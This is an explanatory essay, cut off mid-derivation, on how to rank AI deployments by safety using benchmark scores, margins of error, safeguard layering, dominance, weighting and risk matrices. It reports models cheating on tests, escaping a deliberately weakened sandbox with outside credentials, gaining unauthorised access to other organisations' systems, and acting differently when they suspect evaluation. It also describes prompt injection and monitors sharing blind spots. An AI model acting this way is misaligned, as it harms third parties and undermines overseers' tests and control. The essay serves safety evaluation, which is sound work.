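Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page.

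OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, as iAfrica reports. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Neither Astra nor Argon dominates, since each beats the other on one hazard. Ranking them requires weighing the two hazards against each other, or a use in which only one matters. For instance, a company whose model never reads outside documents faces little risk from prompt injection.

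Testers have to put equal effort into each option because the measured success rate depends on how many attacks they try. For Argon, that rate is 2.3% within 15 attacks. If each attack has the same independent chance of success, the rate would be about 0.16% for a single attack and about 14% within 100.

With 25 scenarios, a single scenario may also cause a small difference in scores. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, while a model that cheats only a fifth of the time in that scenario scores 0.8%. Claude and Astra have nearly these scores. If one scenario caused the gap, customers whose work looked nothing like it might see no difference between the two models.

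Still, low rates are worth comparing carefully. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target should be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. With 100 chances a day, an agent would cheat about once a day at Astra's rate and about four times at Claude's.

### How small a difference counts

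Companies have an easier time comparing their own models, since they can run them all through the same tests. Anthropic did this with a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to keep a model away from everything outside it. The company deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

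| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |

Suppose each model ran once on each of 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so that difference could be chance. Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 scenarios to reduce the margin to 0.2 points. Sonnet 5.5 is 2 points worse than Mythos 5.2, with a margin of about 1.3, so that difference is probably real. The 36-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance.

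A series of small differences can add up to a clear one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran five models 475 times each on its cybersecurity tests and counted how often they cheated. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The margin of error on the difference between any two is about four percentage points. That is too large to rank any model confidently against its neighbour on the list, but GPT-5.4 clearly cheated more often than Claude Mythos Preview.

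Even the difference between the first- and last-ranked models depends on the grading. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. If it caught 90% of GPT-5.4's cheating but only half of Mythos Preview's, both models would have cheated about 16% of the time. Such a gap in detection is possible because the two companies' models tend to cheat in different ways. Unequal error rates in grading can therefore spoil a comparison, though a high error rate alone doesn't necessarily do so.

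### Testing the model or testing the option

Anthropic's sandbox test deliberately departs from deployment conditions because the company wanted to know what its models would do with an opportunity they should rarely get. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Tests like these help estimate what would happen if the safeguards failed. But they rank models rather than the deployment options the company has to choose between.

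Testing a model alone can miss differences between deployments. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so any test of that model without safeguards gives both options the same score. But Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. To rank the two, Anthropic has to test Fable's safeguards and find out how reliably it vets the organisations that use Mythos.

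Filters also need retesting when they change. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. That would be true if the requests that only Fable 5.1 blocked were all harmless. Repeating the same attacks on both versions could show whether they were, which a count of blocks can't.

Accidents during testing are hard to use for the same reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models also ran without the released versions' cybersecurity safeguards. These incidents are therefore weak evidence about what the public version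 would do for an ordinary customer, but much better evidence about in-house testing, which belongs in the ranking because it is also a way of deploying a model.

### Models that suspect a test

Some AI models may now behave more carefully when they think they are being tested, much as restaurant staff might cook more carefully when they think an inspector is in the room. A good test score would then show that a model can behave well, but not that it usually does.

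Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were in an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If suspicion changes behaviour, the test results mostly show how the model behaves when it is suspicious. But a model may consider the possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still act as it would anywhere else.

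A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of test cases in which the model is suspicious, s its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, and u its rate in the others. The test measures

a × s + (1 − a) × u.

AISI's 96% and the 3.1% from Anthropic's sandbox come from different tests, but they can be combined as an illustration. If the model never misbehaved when suspicious, its rate of misbehavior when unsuspecting would be 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%. If suspicion made no difference, that rate would be 3.1%. The test is consistent with any rate in between.

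If Mythos 5 breaks out 39% of the time in use, as it did in the test, Mythos 5.2 would be worse only if it broke out about 24 times as often when unsuspecting as it does when suspicious. That seems unlikely, though nobody has ruled it out. But even a very small effect of suspicion could change the order of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. A large lead in a test is therefore still good evidence about deployment, while a small lead is almost no evidence if one model is more suspicious than the other.

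If two models were equally suspicious and reacted to their suspicion in the same way, both scores would be too low, but their order would probably be right. Mythos 5.2 was more suspicious than the models Anthropic compared it with, so the order of their scores is less reliable.

A model might suspect a test without writing that down, so developers can't measure its suspicion from its written reasoning alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more widespread than the company believes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from AISI, also finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Companies should therefore also use evidence that doesn't come from tests. Anthropic, for example,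 reviews transcripts of its own staff's use of Claude and draws on interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model.

Test results can mislead even when a model doesn't suspect it is being tested. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out that a test predicts behaviour elsewhere only if the behaviour stays much the same across contexts. They offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing, and found the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. Presenting the sure amounts one at a time instead of all together changed this indifference point by about 1.5 tokens for Claude Opus 5, but didn't change it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

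Newer models are generally steadier in this way, which makes them easier to compare. But people may want a model that takes risks with game tokens and is cautious with a patient's medicine, and such a model is harder to predict from a test than one that applies the same calculation to both. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a model's choices between gambles may not predict what it does as an agent with real chances to break rules.

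### Safeguards that fail together

Most deployments have several safeguards. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests and filters both user inputs and model outputs, and each of these three layers fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together against 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same attacks defeat every layer, all three fail together against 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. Testing each layer separately gives a 10% failure rate in both cases, so it can't show which deployment fails a hundred times less often.

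Even a small overlap in the layers' weaknesses can greatly increase the combined failure rate. Suppose 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share, and the layers otherwise fail independently. If each layer still fails against 10% of all attacks, the combined failure rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the 0.1% expected under full independence. Attackers who can make many attempts will also look for the shared weakness, so their attacks may succeed more often than average.

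Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to alignment research. Safety engineers often practise "defence in depth", using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai take seven alignment techniques, including training on human ratings, debates between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations, and ask which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers' unwillingness to accept the loss of performance that a technique requires. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many ways of failing, though with notable variation among them.

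The analysis is theoretical, so it can't quantify the overlap. It also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which many deployments rely on and which may fail for different reasons. Still, it would be rash to multiply the failure rates of several alignment techniques as if the techniques failed independently.

Their argument also affects which safeguard a company should add. For example, a company's filter might miss 10 of every 100 attacks. The company could add safeguard A, which misses only 5 of every 100, all of them among the filter's 10, or safeguard B, which misses 20 of every 100, independently of the filter. Of every 100 attacks, 5 would get through both layers with A but only 2 with B, even though B alone misses four times as many as A.

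The simplest remedy is to attack the whole stack at once, as FAR.AI did. Its results suggest that layers can work well together, since Timm and colleagues attribute the most robust safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. But the results don't show how the layers would fare against an untested kind of attack. A company that uses an AI monitor to watch an AI agent should be especially careful, because the two could easily share blind spots if they are versions of the same model.

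### Ranking companies' promises

Some published rankings compare what AI companies have promised rather than what their systems do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the written safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. These covered how each company would identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how it would organise its decisions. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance.

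As with justice, ranking the companies doesn't require an ideal, because the study's criteria and their weights already put them in order. The study nevertheless maintains that assessing frameworks requires one, and takes it largely from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It also offers a more practical target based on the best practice among the twelve companies for each criterion. A company that adopted all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median.

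A framework score doesn't measure the risk of a particular deployment. One document covers everything a company releases, so its score can't distinguish Fable from Mythos. According to the study, companies may not do what their documents promise, and the scoring involves judgement and checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company with a thin framework could have filters that work better than those of a company with a detailed one.

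The scores are more useful for predicting what a company will do when something goes wrong. Two deployments might do equally well in today's tests, but one company may have promised to pause if its safeguards prove inadequate, while the other says only that it "may consider" pausing. A customer who expects to depend on the system for years has some reason to prefer the first company, provided it keeps its promises.

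### A checklist for three verdicts

A verdict should name a particular harm and the conditions of use, as in "safer against known jailbreaks in chat".

Say "A is safer than B" if all of these hold:

- Both options took the same tests with the same effort, or any inequality favoured B.
- Each ran with all the safeguards it will have in use, and testers attacked them together.
- The difference is larger than its margin of error.
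- Unequal grading errors, or unequal suspicion of being in a test, would have to be implausibly large to reverse the order.

Say "no difference shown" if:

- The comparison was fair, but the difference is within its margin of error.
- You can state the largest difference that the results leave open. If that is smaller than any difference you decided beforehand to care about, you can treat the options as equally safe for this harm.

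Say "cannot tell" if any of these holds:

- Nobody has tested one of the options under the relevant conditions.
- Testers examined the safeguards only one at a time, and the ranking depends on their failing independently.
- A known flaw in the comparison could plausibly reverse the order. In that case, name the flaw and the test that would remove it.

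## Building a partial ranking from several kinds of harm

A company's tests might show that one option is safer against jailbreaks and another is safer against accidents. To rank the two overall, the company has to weigh these harms against each other. Giving every option a single risk score would be simplest, but that requires a common scale for all the harms.

### Why one scale is hard to get

In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue that making a model better at its work doesn't make it safer in every respect. Some harms come from incompetence, as when police rely on a prediction program that has learned biased patterns from its data. Others come from misdirected competence, as when a capable AI pursues goals its developers never intended and hides them from the people in charge. A more competent model may do less harm of the first kind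 and more of the second, which would make it harder to find a common scale for both.

The main example is hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts. People who worry about misinformation want developers to reduce hallucination. People who worry about an AI takeover may object unless developers also take specific countermeasures, because a more competent model could be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately underperforming on tests of its abilities.

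Flattery raises a similar problem. A developer could make a chatbot less likely to agree with mistaken users by giving it better access to the facts, so that it can, for example, dispute a crank scientific theory. But the model might then also understand its own situation better, which could help it scheme, and the developer would have more power to override what users believe.

The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure the size of these effects. Jha and colleagues leave to later research the question of how often reducing hallucinations measurably improves a model's capacity for scheming. They accept that some measures, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, help with several harms at once. So a company shouldn't assume that every improvement makes another harm worse, but a single "alignment score" could hide the cases where one does.

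Harms also come in different units. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, erosion of trust and violations of rights, and observe that these "may seem incommensurable" when added up. Developers' safety frameworks mostly avoid the problem by accepting or rejecting each risk separately.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a method for assessing AI risk in which the people affected only have to sort harms into ordered levels of severity, such as minor, moderate and severe, without saying how far apart the levels are. This seems sensible, since hardly anyone could say how many stolen credit cards are as bad as one broken leg. But a company can't meaningfully add or average the resulting ratings, because they only express an order.

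### Four options and three harms

Suppose a company has four options and scores each of them for three harms, from 0 to 10, where lower is better. "Concentration of power" is the danger that whoever controls the AI gains too much power over everyone else. With invented scores, the table might look like this:

| Option | Misuse | Accident | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 9 | 6 | 2 |
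| Filtered release | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Vetted partners | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| In-house use | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Open release is the worst option for misuse because criminals get the model along with everyone else. In-house use keeps the model from almost all criminals, but it gives the company a powerful tool that nobody else can use.

Dominance is the least controversial way to rank these options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every harm and better on at least one. Filtered release dominates open release because it is better on misuse (5 against 9) and accidents (5 against 6) and equal on concentration of power. This is the only case of dominance among the options. Vetted partners comes close to dominating in-house use, but it is one point worse on misuse.

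Dominance therefore ranks only one of the six pairs. The company can drop open release, which leaves three maximal options.

It can rely on this result even if its scores express only an order, as in *AI Harmonics*, because dominance depends only on which of two scores is lower. Dominance therefore ignores the size of a difference. Vetted partners is seven points better than open release on misuse and two points better on accidents, but three points worse on concentration of power, so dominance can't rank them. It still couldn't if open release had scored 4.9 on concentration of power instead of 2, leaving vetted partners only 0.1 points worse.

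Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of harms gets longer. Suppose two options are equally likely to be the better one on any given harm, independently of the other harms. The chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n harms, which is one in four for three harms and one in 512 for ten. A company that lists every harm it can think of may therefore be unable to rank any of its options by dominance.

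### Letting people disagree about the weights

To rank more pairs, the company has to judge how much each harm matters, but it doesn't need exact weights. Suppose its staff and advisers agree to give accidents a weight of 0.2 but disagree about misuse, with their weights ranging from 0.4 to 0.6. Concentration of power gets the rest, so that the three weights add up to 1.

Let m be the weight on misuse. The overall score for open release is 9m + 6 × 0.2 + 2 × (0.8 − m), which simplifies to 7m + 2.8. The other scores follow in the same way:

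| Option | Overall score | m = 0.4 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 7m + 2.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Filtered release | 3m + 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Vetted partners | 4.8 − 3m | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| In-house use | 6.6 − 6m | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The vetted-partners option comes first throughout, though it ties with in-house use when m is 0.6. Open release always comes last. Filtered release does better than in-house use when m is below about 0.44 and worse when m is higher, so those two stay unranked relative to each other.

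This is Amartya Sen's intersection method. It takes all the weightings that people could reasonably defend and keeps only the comparisons that come out the same under every one. Here it ranks five of the six pairs, even though the argument about misuse remains unsettled. The ranking is also consistent, because if every weighting puts X above Y and Y above Z, every weighting also puts X above Z.

The company only has to check m at 0.4 and 0.6. The difference between two options' overall scores changes linearly with m, so an option that is ahead at both values is ahead everywhere between them. If several weights vary at once, checking the most extreme combinations is enough.

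If the company admits every possible weighting, including those that put all the weight on one harm, it can rank two deployments only when one dominates the other. A single weighting gives a complete ranking. The company can rank more pairs by admitting fewer weightings, but each weighting it excludes may reflect somebody's view.

Whoever decides which weightings to admit therefore has a lot of influence over the ranking. Vetted partners beats filtered release only if the misuse weight, m, is above about 0.37. If the company had also consulted people who would give misuse a weight of 0.3, it couldn't have ranked the two. The agreed weight for accidents also matters. With 0.1 for accidents and 0.4 for misuse, filtered release scores 3.5 and vetted partners 3.7. The company should therefore publish the weights at which the order changes, so that readers who would choose other weights can check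 whether the ranking holds for them.

Weighting also requires the distances between scores to be meaningful. Suppose the company's scores show only order, and it relabels the misuse score of filtered release from 5 to 3. The order on misuse doesn't change, since 3 still lies between 2 and 9. But with m at 0.4, filtered release now scores 3.0 overall and beats vetted partners. A company that has only severity levels such as "moderate" and "severe" should use only dominance, or find a way to specify how far apart the levels are.

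When setting weights, it also helps to ask people how bad an increase in one risk is compared with an increase in another, because "How important are accidents?" has no clear answer. For example, weights of 0.2 on accidents and 0.4 on misuse mean that one extra point of accident risk is as bad as half an extra point of misuse risk, which people can sensibly discuss.

A more serious objection is that a weighted sum lets a good score on one harm make up for a terrible score on another. Some industries accept this. Ziosi and colleagues describe the GALE ("globally at least equivalent") principle, under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. They note that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole AI model unacceptable. Someone who thinks it should might reject in-house use for its 7 on concentration of power, however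 low its total. That person needs an absolute limit on each harm as well as a ranking.

### When the size of the harm is uncertain

A single score also fails to distinguish a steady stream of small mistakes from a slim chance of disaster, since both could produce an accident score of 5. Economists and financial analysts address this problem with stochastic dominance, which compares the full probability distributions of possible losses.

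Suppose option A causes a loss of 10 with probability 0.1, option B causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.01, and neither causes any other loss. Both have an average loss of 1, so a company that looked only at averages would call them equally safe.

Let L(A) and L(B) be the losses. A is at least as safe as B by first-order stochastic dominance if, for every amount t,

P(L(A) > t) ≤ P(L(B) > t).

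This condition means that, for any size of loss, A is no more likely than B to exceed it. When it holds, everyone who prefers smaller losses can agree that A is at least as safe as B, however much they dislike each size of loss. Here it holds in neither direction, so the two options are unranked at first order. A is more likely to cause some loss (0.1 against 0.01), but only B can cause a loss above 50.

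Second-order stochastic dominance uses a weaker test. A is at least as safe as B if, for every t,

E[max(L(A) − t, 0)] ≤ E[max(L(B) − t, 0)],

where E stands for the average. Imagine an insurer that pays for any part of a loss above an excess of t. A passes if the insurer should expect to pay no more for A than for B, whatever the excess.

| Excess t | Expected payment for A | Expected payment for B |
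|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 |

A never costs the insurer more than B, and usually costs it less, so A is safer at second order. Anyone who thinks each extra unit of loss is at least as bad as the one before can agree. For example, if the badness of a loss is its square, the average badness is 10 for A and 100 for B.

That assumption is reasonable for society, since a disaster that overwhelms the hospitals is usually worse than the same number of injuries spread over a decade. It may not match the company's own interests. If the company has assets of only 20, it can't pay more than that, so its expected payment is 1 under A but only 0.2 under B, where other people bear most of the disaster's losses. The calculation should therefore include everyone's losses.

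Second-order dominance can never rank an option above one with a lower average loss, however terrible the disasters it avoids. For example, if B's probability of disaster were 0.009 instead of 0.01, its average loss would be 0.9. B would then cost the insurer less than A with no excess and more with an excess of 50, so the options would be unranked again. Someone who would accept a slightly higher average loss to avoid a catastrophe has to make a stronger assumption about how bad catastrophes are, or set a limit on their probability.

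### Stochastic dominance in tests of language models

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, applied both orders of stochastic dominance to two risks of language models: straying from instructions and writing toxic text. For the first risk, they compared 12 models on 5,000 test items, using eight automatic measures of each answer.

The method first combines the eight measures into one score for each answer. It converts the answer's result on each measure to a percentile among all the models' answers, then takes a weighted geometric mean of these percentiles, using preset weights. It then compares the models' distributions of scores. One model dominates another at second order if the average score of its worst 1% of answers is at least as high as that of the other model's worst 1%, and the same holds for the worst 5%, the worst 20% and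 every other percentage up to 100%.

Real distributions often cross, so strict dominance would leave many models unranked. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measured how badly dominance fails. At first order, they line up the two distributions percentile by percentile and square the gaps. The "violation ratio" is the share of the total squared gap that comes from percentiles where the supposedly dominant option is worse. For options A and B above, A is worse by 10 over 9% of the distribution, which contributes 100 × 0.09 = 9. B is worse by 90 over 1% of it, which contributes 8,100 × 0.01 = 81. The violation ratio for "A dominates B" is 9/90, or 0.1, so A nearly dominates B even at first order. It would pass at two of the thresholds they tried, 0.25 and 0.4, but not at their strictest, 0.08.

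To avoid choosing a threshold, they also ranked each model by its average violation ratio against all the others. This gives a complete ranking, but one that depends partly on conventions, such as squaring the gaps and fixing the weights in advance. Someone who wants only the comparisons that every careful person must accept should stop at the partial order.

The paper's clearest finding concerns the "mean win rate", which public leaderboards often use. It measures how often a model's answers beat other models' answers, but not how bad the losing answers are. A model that is slightly better on 90 prompts and appalling on 10 would score well. One model, Flan-T5, ranked sixth of 12 by mean win rate but close to last by all the other methods. A company that chose a model by win rate could easily pick one with unusually bad failures.

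For toxicity, Nitsure and colleagues gave five models (all of them now long out of date) about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, and collected ten completions of each. An automatic checker scored the text for six properties, including insults and threats. The order depended on whether the checker saw the prompt as well as the completion:

| Rank | Completion only | Prompt and completion |
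|---|---|---|
| 1 (least toxic) | MPT 30b | MPT 30b |
| 2 | Llama 2 7b | Falcon 40b |
| 3 | Llama 2 13b | Llama 2 7b |
| 4 | Falcon 40b | Llama 2 13b |
| 5 | Llama 2 70b | Llama 2 70b |

There are good arguments for checking a completion with its prompt and for checking it alone, since a completion can look harmless alone and be vile in context, but a model shouldn't be blamed for a toxic prompt. The intersection method works here too. Both lists put MPT first, Llama 2 70b last and Llama 2 7b above Llama 2 13b. They disagree only on how Falcon compares with the two smaller Llama models, so the method ranks eight of the ten pairs.

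Later work avoids combining the measures into one score. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) extends near-dominance at first order to several measures at once and uses it to compare language models. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) is closer to Sen's approach. It compares classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, and can combine measures with meaningful distances between values, such as accuracy, with measures that only have an order, such as "fast, medium, slow".

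Their method ranks one classifier at least as high as another only if its expected value is at least as high under every way of valuing results that respects this information. Nobody has to choose weights. The classifiers that no other classifier strictly beats form the "GSD-front" (for generalised stochastic dominance).

One of their examples shows why this can rank more pairs than ordinary dominance. Two classifiers, here called X and Y, work on four sets of data:

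| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75%, slow | 85%, fast | 91%, fast | 96%, slow |
| Y | 99%, slow | 91%, fast | 85%, fast | 75%, slow |

Neither dominates the other set by set, since X is more accurate on the last two sets and Y on the first two. But Y's results are the same as X's in a different order, except that Y's best result is 99% instead of 96%. If the four sets are equally likely, Y is better under any sensible way of valuing the results. Jansen and colleagues prove that the GSD-front never contains an option that ordinary dominance would exclude, so a company that uses it can only narrow the list.

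This reasoning holds only if it doesn't matter which set a result comes from. If the four sets were four groups of patients, choosing Y over X would help the first two groups and hurt the last two. A company ranking deployments should apply the method within each group of people who bear the risk before pooling the groups.

In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) used the GSD-front to compare human continuations of 50 prompts with those from five methods of choosing a language model's next word. The criteria were an automatic measure and two people's ratings on a five-point scale. The two raters were members of the team, though they didn't know which texts were human. None of the five methods dominated the human writers. The study measured quality, not harm, but a company could use the same method with measures of harm.

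### When nobody knows the probabilities

Stochastic dominance still requires probabilities, which a company often knows only roughly. Suppose it knows that option A causes its loss of 10 with probability 0.1, but estimates option B's chance of disaster from 1,000 simulated trials, 10 of which ended in disaster. The 95% interval for that chance is about 0.5% to 1.8%. A is safer by second-order dominance if the true chance is 1% or more, but the two are unranked if it is 0.5%.

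The company can deal with this by replacing its single estimate with S, the set of all probability distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out. One option ranks at least as safe as another if its expected harm is no higher under every distribution in S. This is the intersection method again, with probabilities in place of weights. The company can also require second-order dominance under every distribution in S, as with A and B. If it ran 10,000 trials and 130 ended badly, the interval would be about 1.1% to 1.5%, and A would be safer across that whole interval.

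Critics can object that a partial ranking is useless where it matters most, because deep uncertainty leaves almost everything unranked. With a weight of 0.5 on misuse, the four options have overall scores of 6.3, 4.1, 3.3 and 3.6. If every score could be a third too high or too low, open release might score between 4.2 and 8.4, and vetted partners between 2.2 and 4.4. Those ranges overlap, as do the ranges of every other pair. Estimates of rare disasters could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

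Garces Arias and colleagues found that a small doubt about their prompts was enough to undermine their conclusion. It would remain statistically significant if one of the 50 prompts came from a quite different source, but not if two did.

A company can rank two options even when their estimated ranges of harm overlap, if both depend on the same unknowns and one does less harm whatever those unknowns turn out to be. Suppose between 100 and 10,000 people a year will try to use a model for fraud. Every attempt on an unfiltered release succeeds, and filters stop 90% of attempts. The company should expect 100 to 10,000 frauds a year from the unfiltered release and 10 to 1,000 from the filtered one. These ranges overlap, but the number of would-be fraudsters is the same for both releases, so the filtered release has a tenth as many frauds whatever that number is. A company should therefore compare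 options under one assumption at a time instead of comparing their ranges.

This doesn't help when the options depend on different unknowns. Vetted access depends on how well partners guard their accounts, and a filtered release depends on how often the filters fail, so learning about one barely helps the company estimate the other. Unlikely catastrophes make ranking hardest. If the company can't rule out a one in 1,000 chance that in-house use leads to a loss of 10,000, it has to allow for an extra 10 in that option's expected harm, which outweighs scores of 3 to 6. The extra 10 cancels out if the other options carry the same chance of the same loss. But if it might apply only to in-house use, the company can't rank in-house use above any other option.

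The company could restore some rankings by dropping the most far-fetched distributions from S, but it would have to defend each exclusion, just as it has to defend excluding a weighting. Ziosi and colleagues point to a more systematic approach, Robust Decision Making, which analysts of climate and disaster risk use to test options against many plausible futures. Kalra and Groves's study of driverless cars used a similar method. The approach is largely untested on frontier AI. It probably works best where analysts can list the main uncertainties, which is much easier for driving than for the long-term behaviour of a new kind of AI.

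### How risk matrices go wrong

Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a matrix as one way to express a risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a similar method, which combines levels of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. Each likelihood level covers a factor of ten.

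*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that risk matrices can rate smaller risks above larger ones. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random.

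The simplest risk matrix has two bands on each axis. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with anything below 0.5 counting as low, and risk is frequency times severity. A hazard that is low on both is rated low, and one that is high on only one is rated medium. Suppose also that severe hazards are rarer, so that frequency equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 then has frequency 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, and is rated low. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05 and a risk of 0.035, a quarter as much, but is rated medium. Under this relationship, every low-rated hazard has a risk above 0.125 and every medium-rated one has a risk of at most 0.125. The matrix therefore puts every pair of low-rated and medium-rated hazards in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get about half of them right.

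Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked whether this happens in practice. They used Canadian data on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, where the more severe infections were much rarer (rank correlation −0.81). The matrix put none of the real infections in the wrong order, although among those it rated low, the largest risk was about 1,000 times the smallest. A reversal appeared only when the team added invented hazards that fitted the pattern in the data. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, but rated a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

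AI risks probably fit the dangerous pattern too, since chatbots make small mistakes every day and catastrophes are rare. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern wherever people have worked to make the worst outcomes less likely, as most safeguards are meant to do.

Coarse bands can spoil a ranking of options as well. Suppose the company replaces its scores with "low" for anything below 5 and "high" for 5 or more:

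| Option | Misuse | Accident | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | High | High | Low |
| Filtered release | High | High | Low |
| Vetted partners | Low | Low | High |
| In-house use | Low | High | High |

Open and filtered release now look identical, so the company has lost the only comparison that dominance gave it. The bands also make vetted partners wrongly appear to dominate in-house use, because they hide in-house use's one-point advantage on misuse. Someone who weighted misuse at 0.7, accidents at 0.2 and concentration of power at 0.1 would rank in-house use first, with a score of 2.4 against 2.7 for vetted partners.

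*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems of this sort and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. This is good advice if a company has usable numbers, even if they are only ranges. A company without them can still use a matrix as a partial ranking, by treating one risk as larger than another only if it is in a higher band for both likelihood and severity. With two bands for each and hazards spread evenly over the four cells, this rule ranks one pair of hazards in eight.

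## Designing an option that is safer than a baseline when values are not fully specified

A company can sometimes build a new option and prove how it compares with a baseline, even though nobody has written down everything that people value. The proof might show that the new option does no worse than the baseline, or that it does at most 100 times as much harm. To prove this, the company has to assume something about the baseline, about how others will behave, or about the range of values people might hold.

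### Quantilizers

An AI that pursues an incomplete objective as hard as it can may take extreme actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, had just written a paper proposing a more cautious design, which she called a quantilizer.

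A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as how human traders act on an ordinary day. The quantilizer ranks these actions by its objective, keeps only the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that at random. If q is 1, it imitates the traders. As q shrinks towards zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action a trader might conceivably take.

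Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

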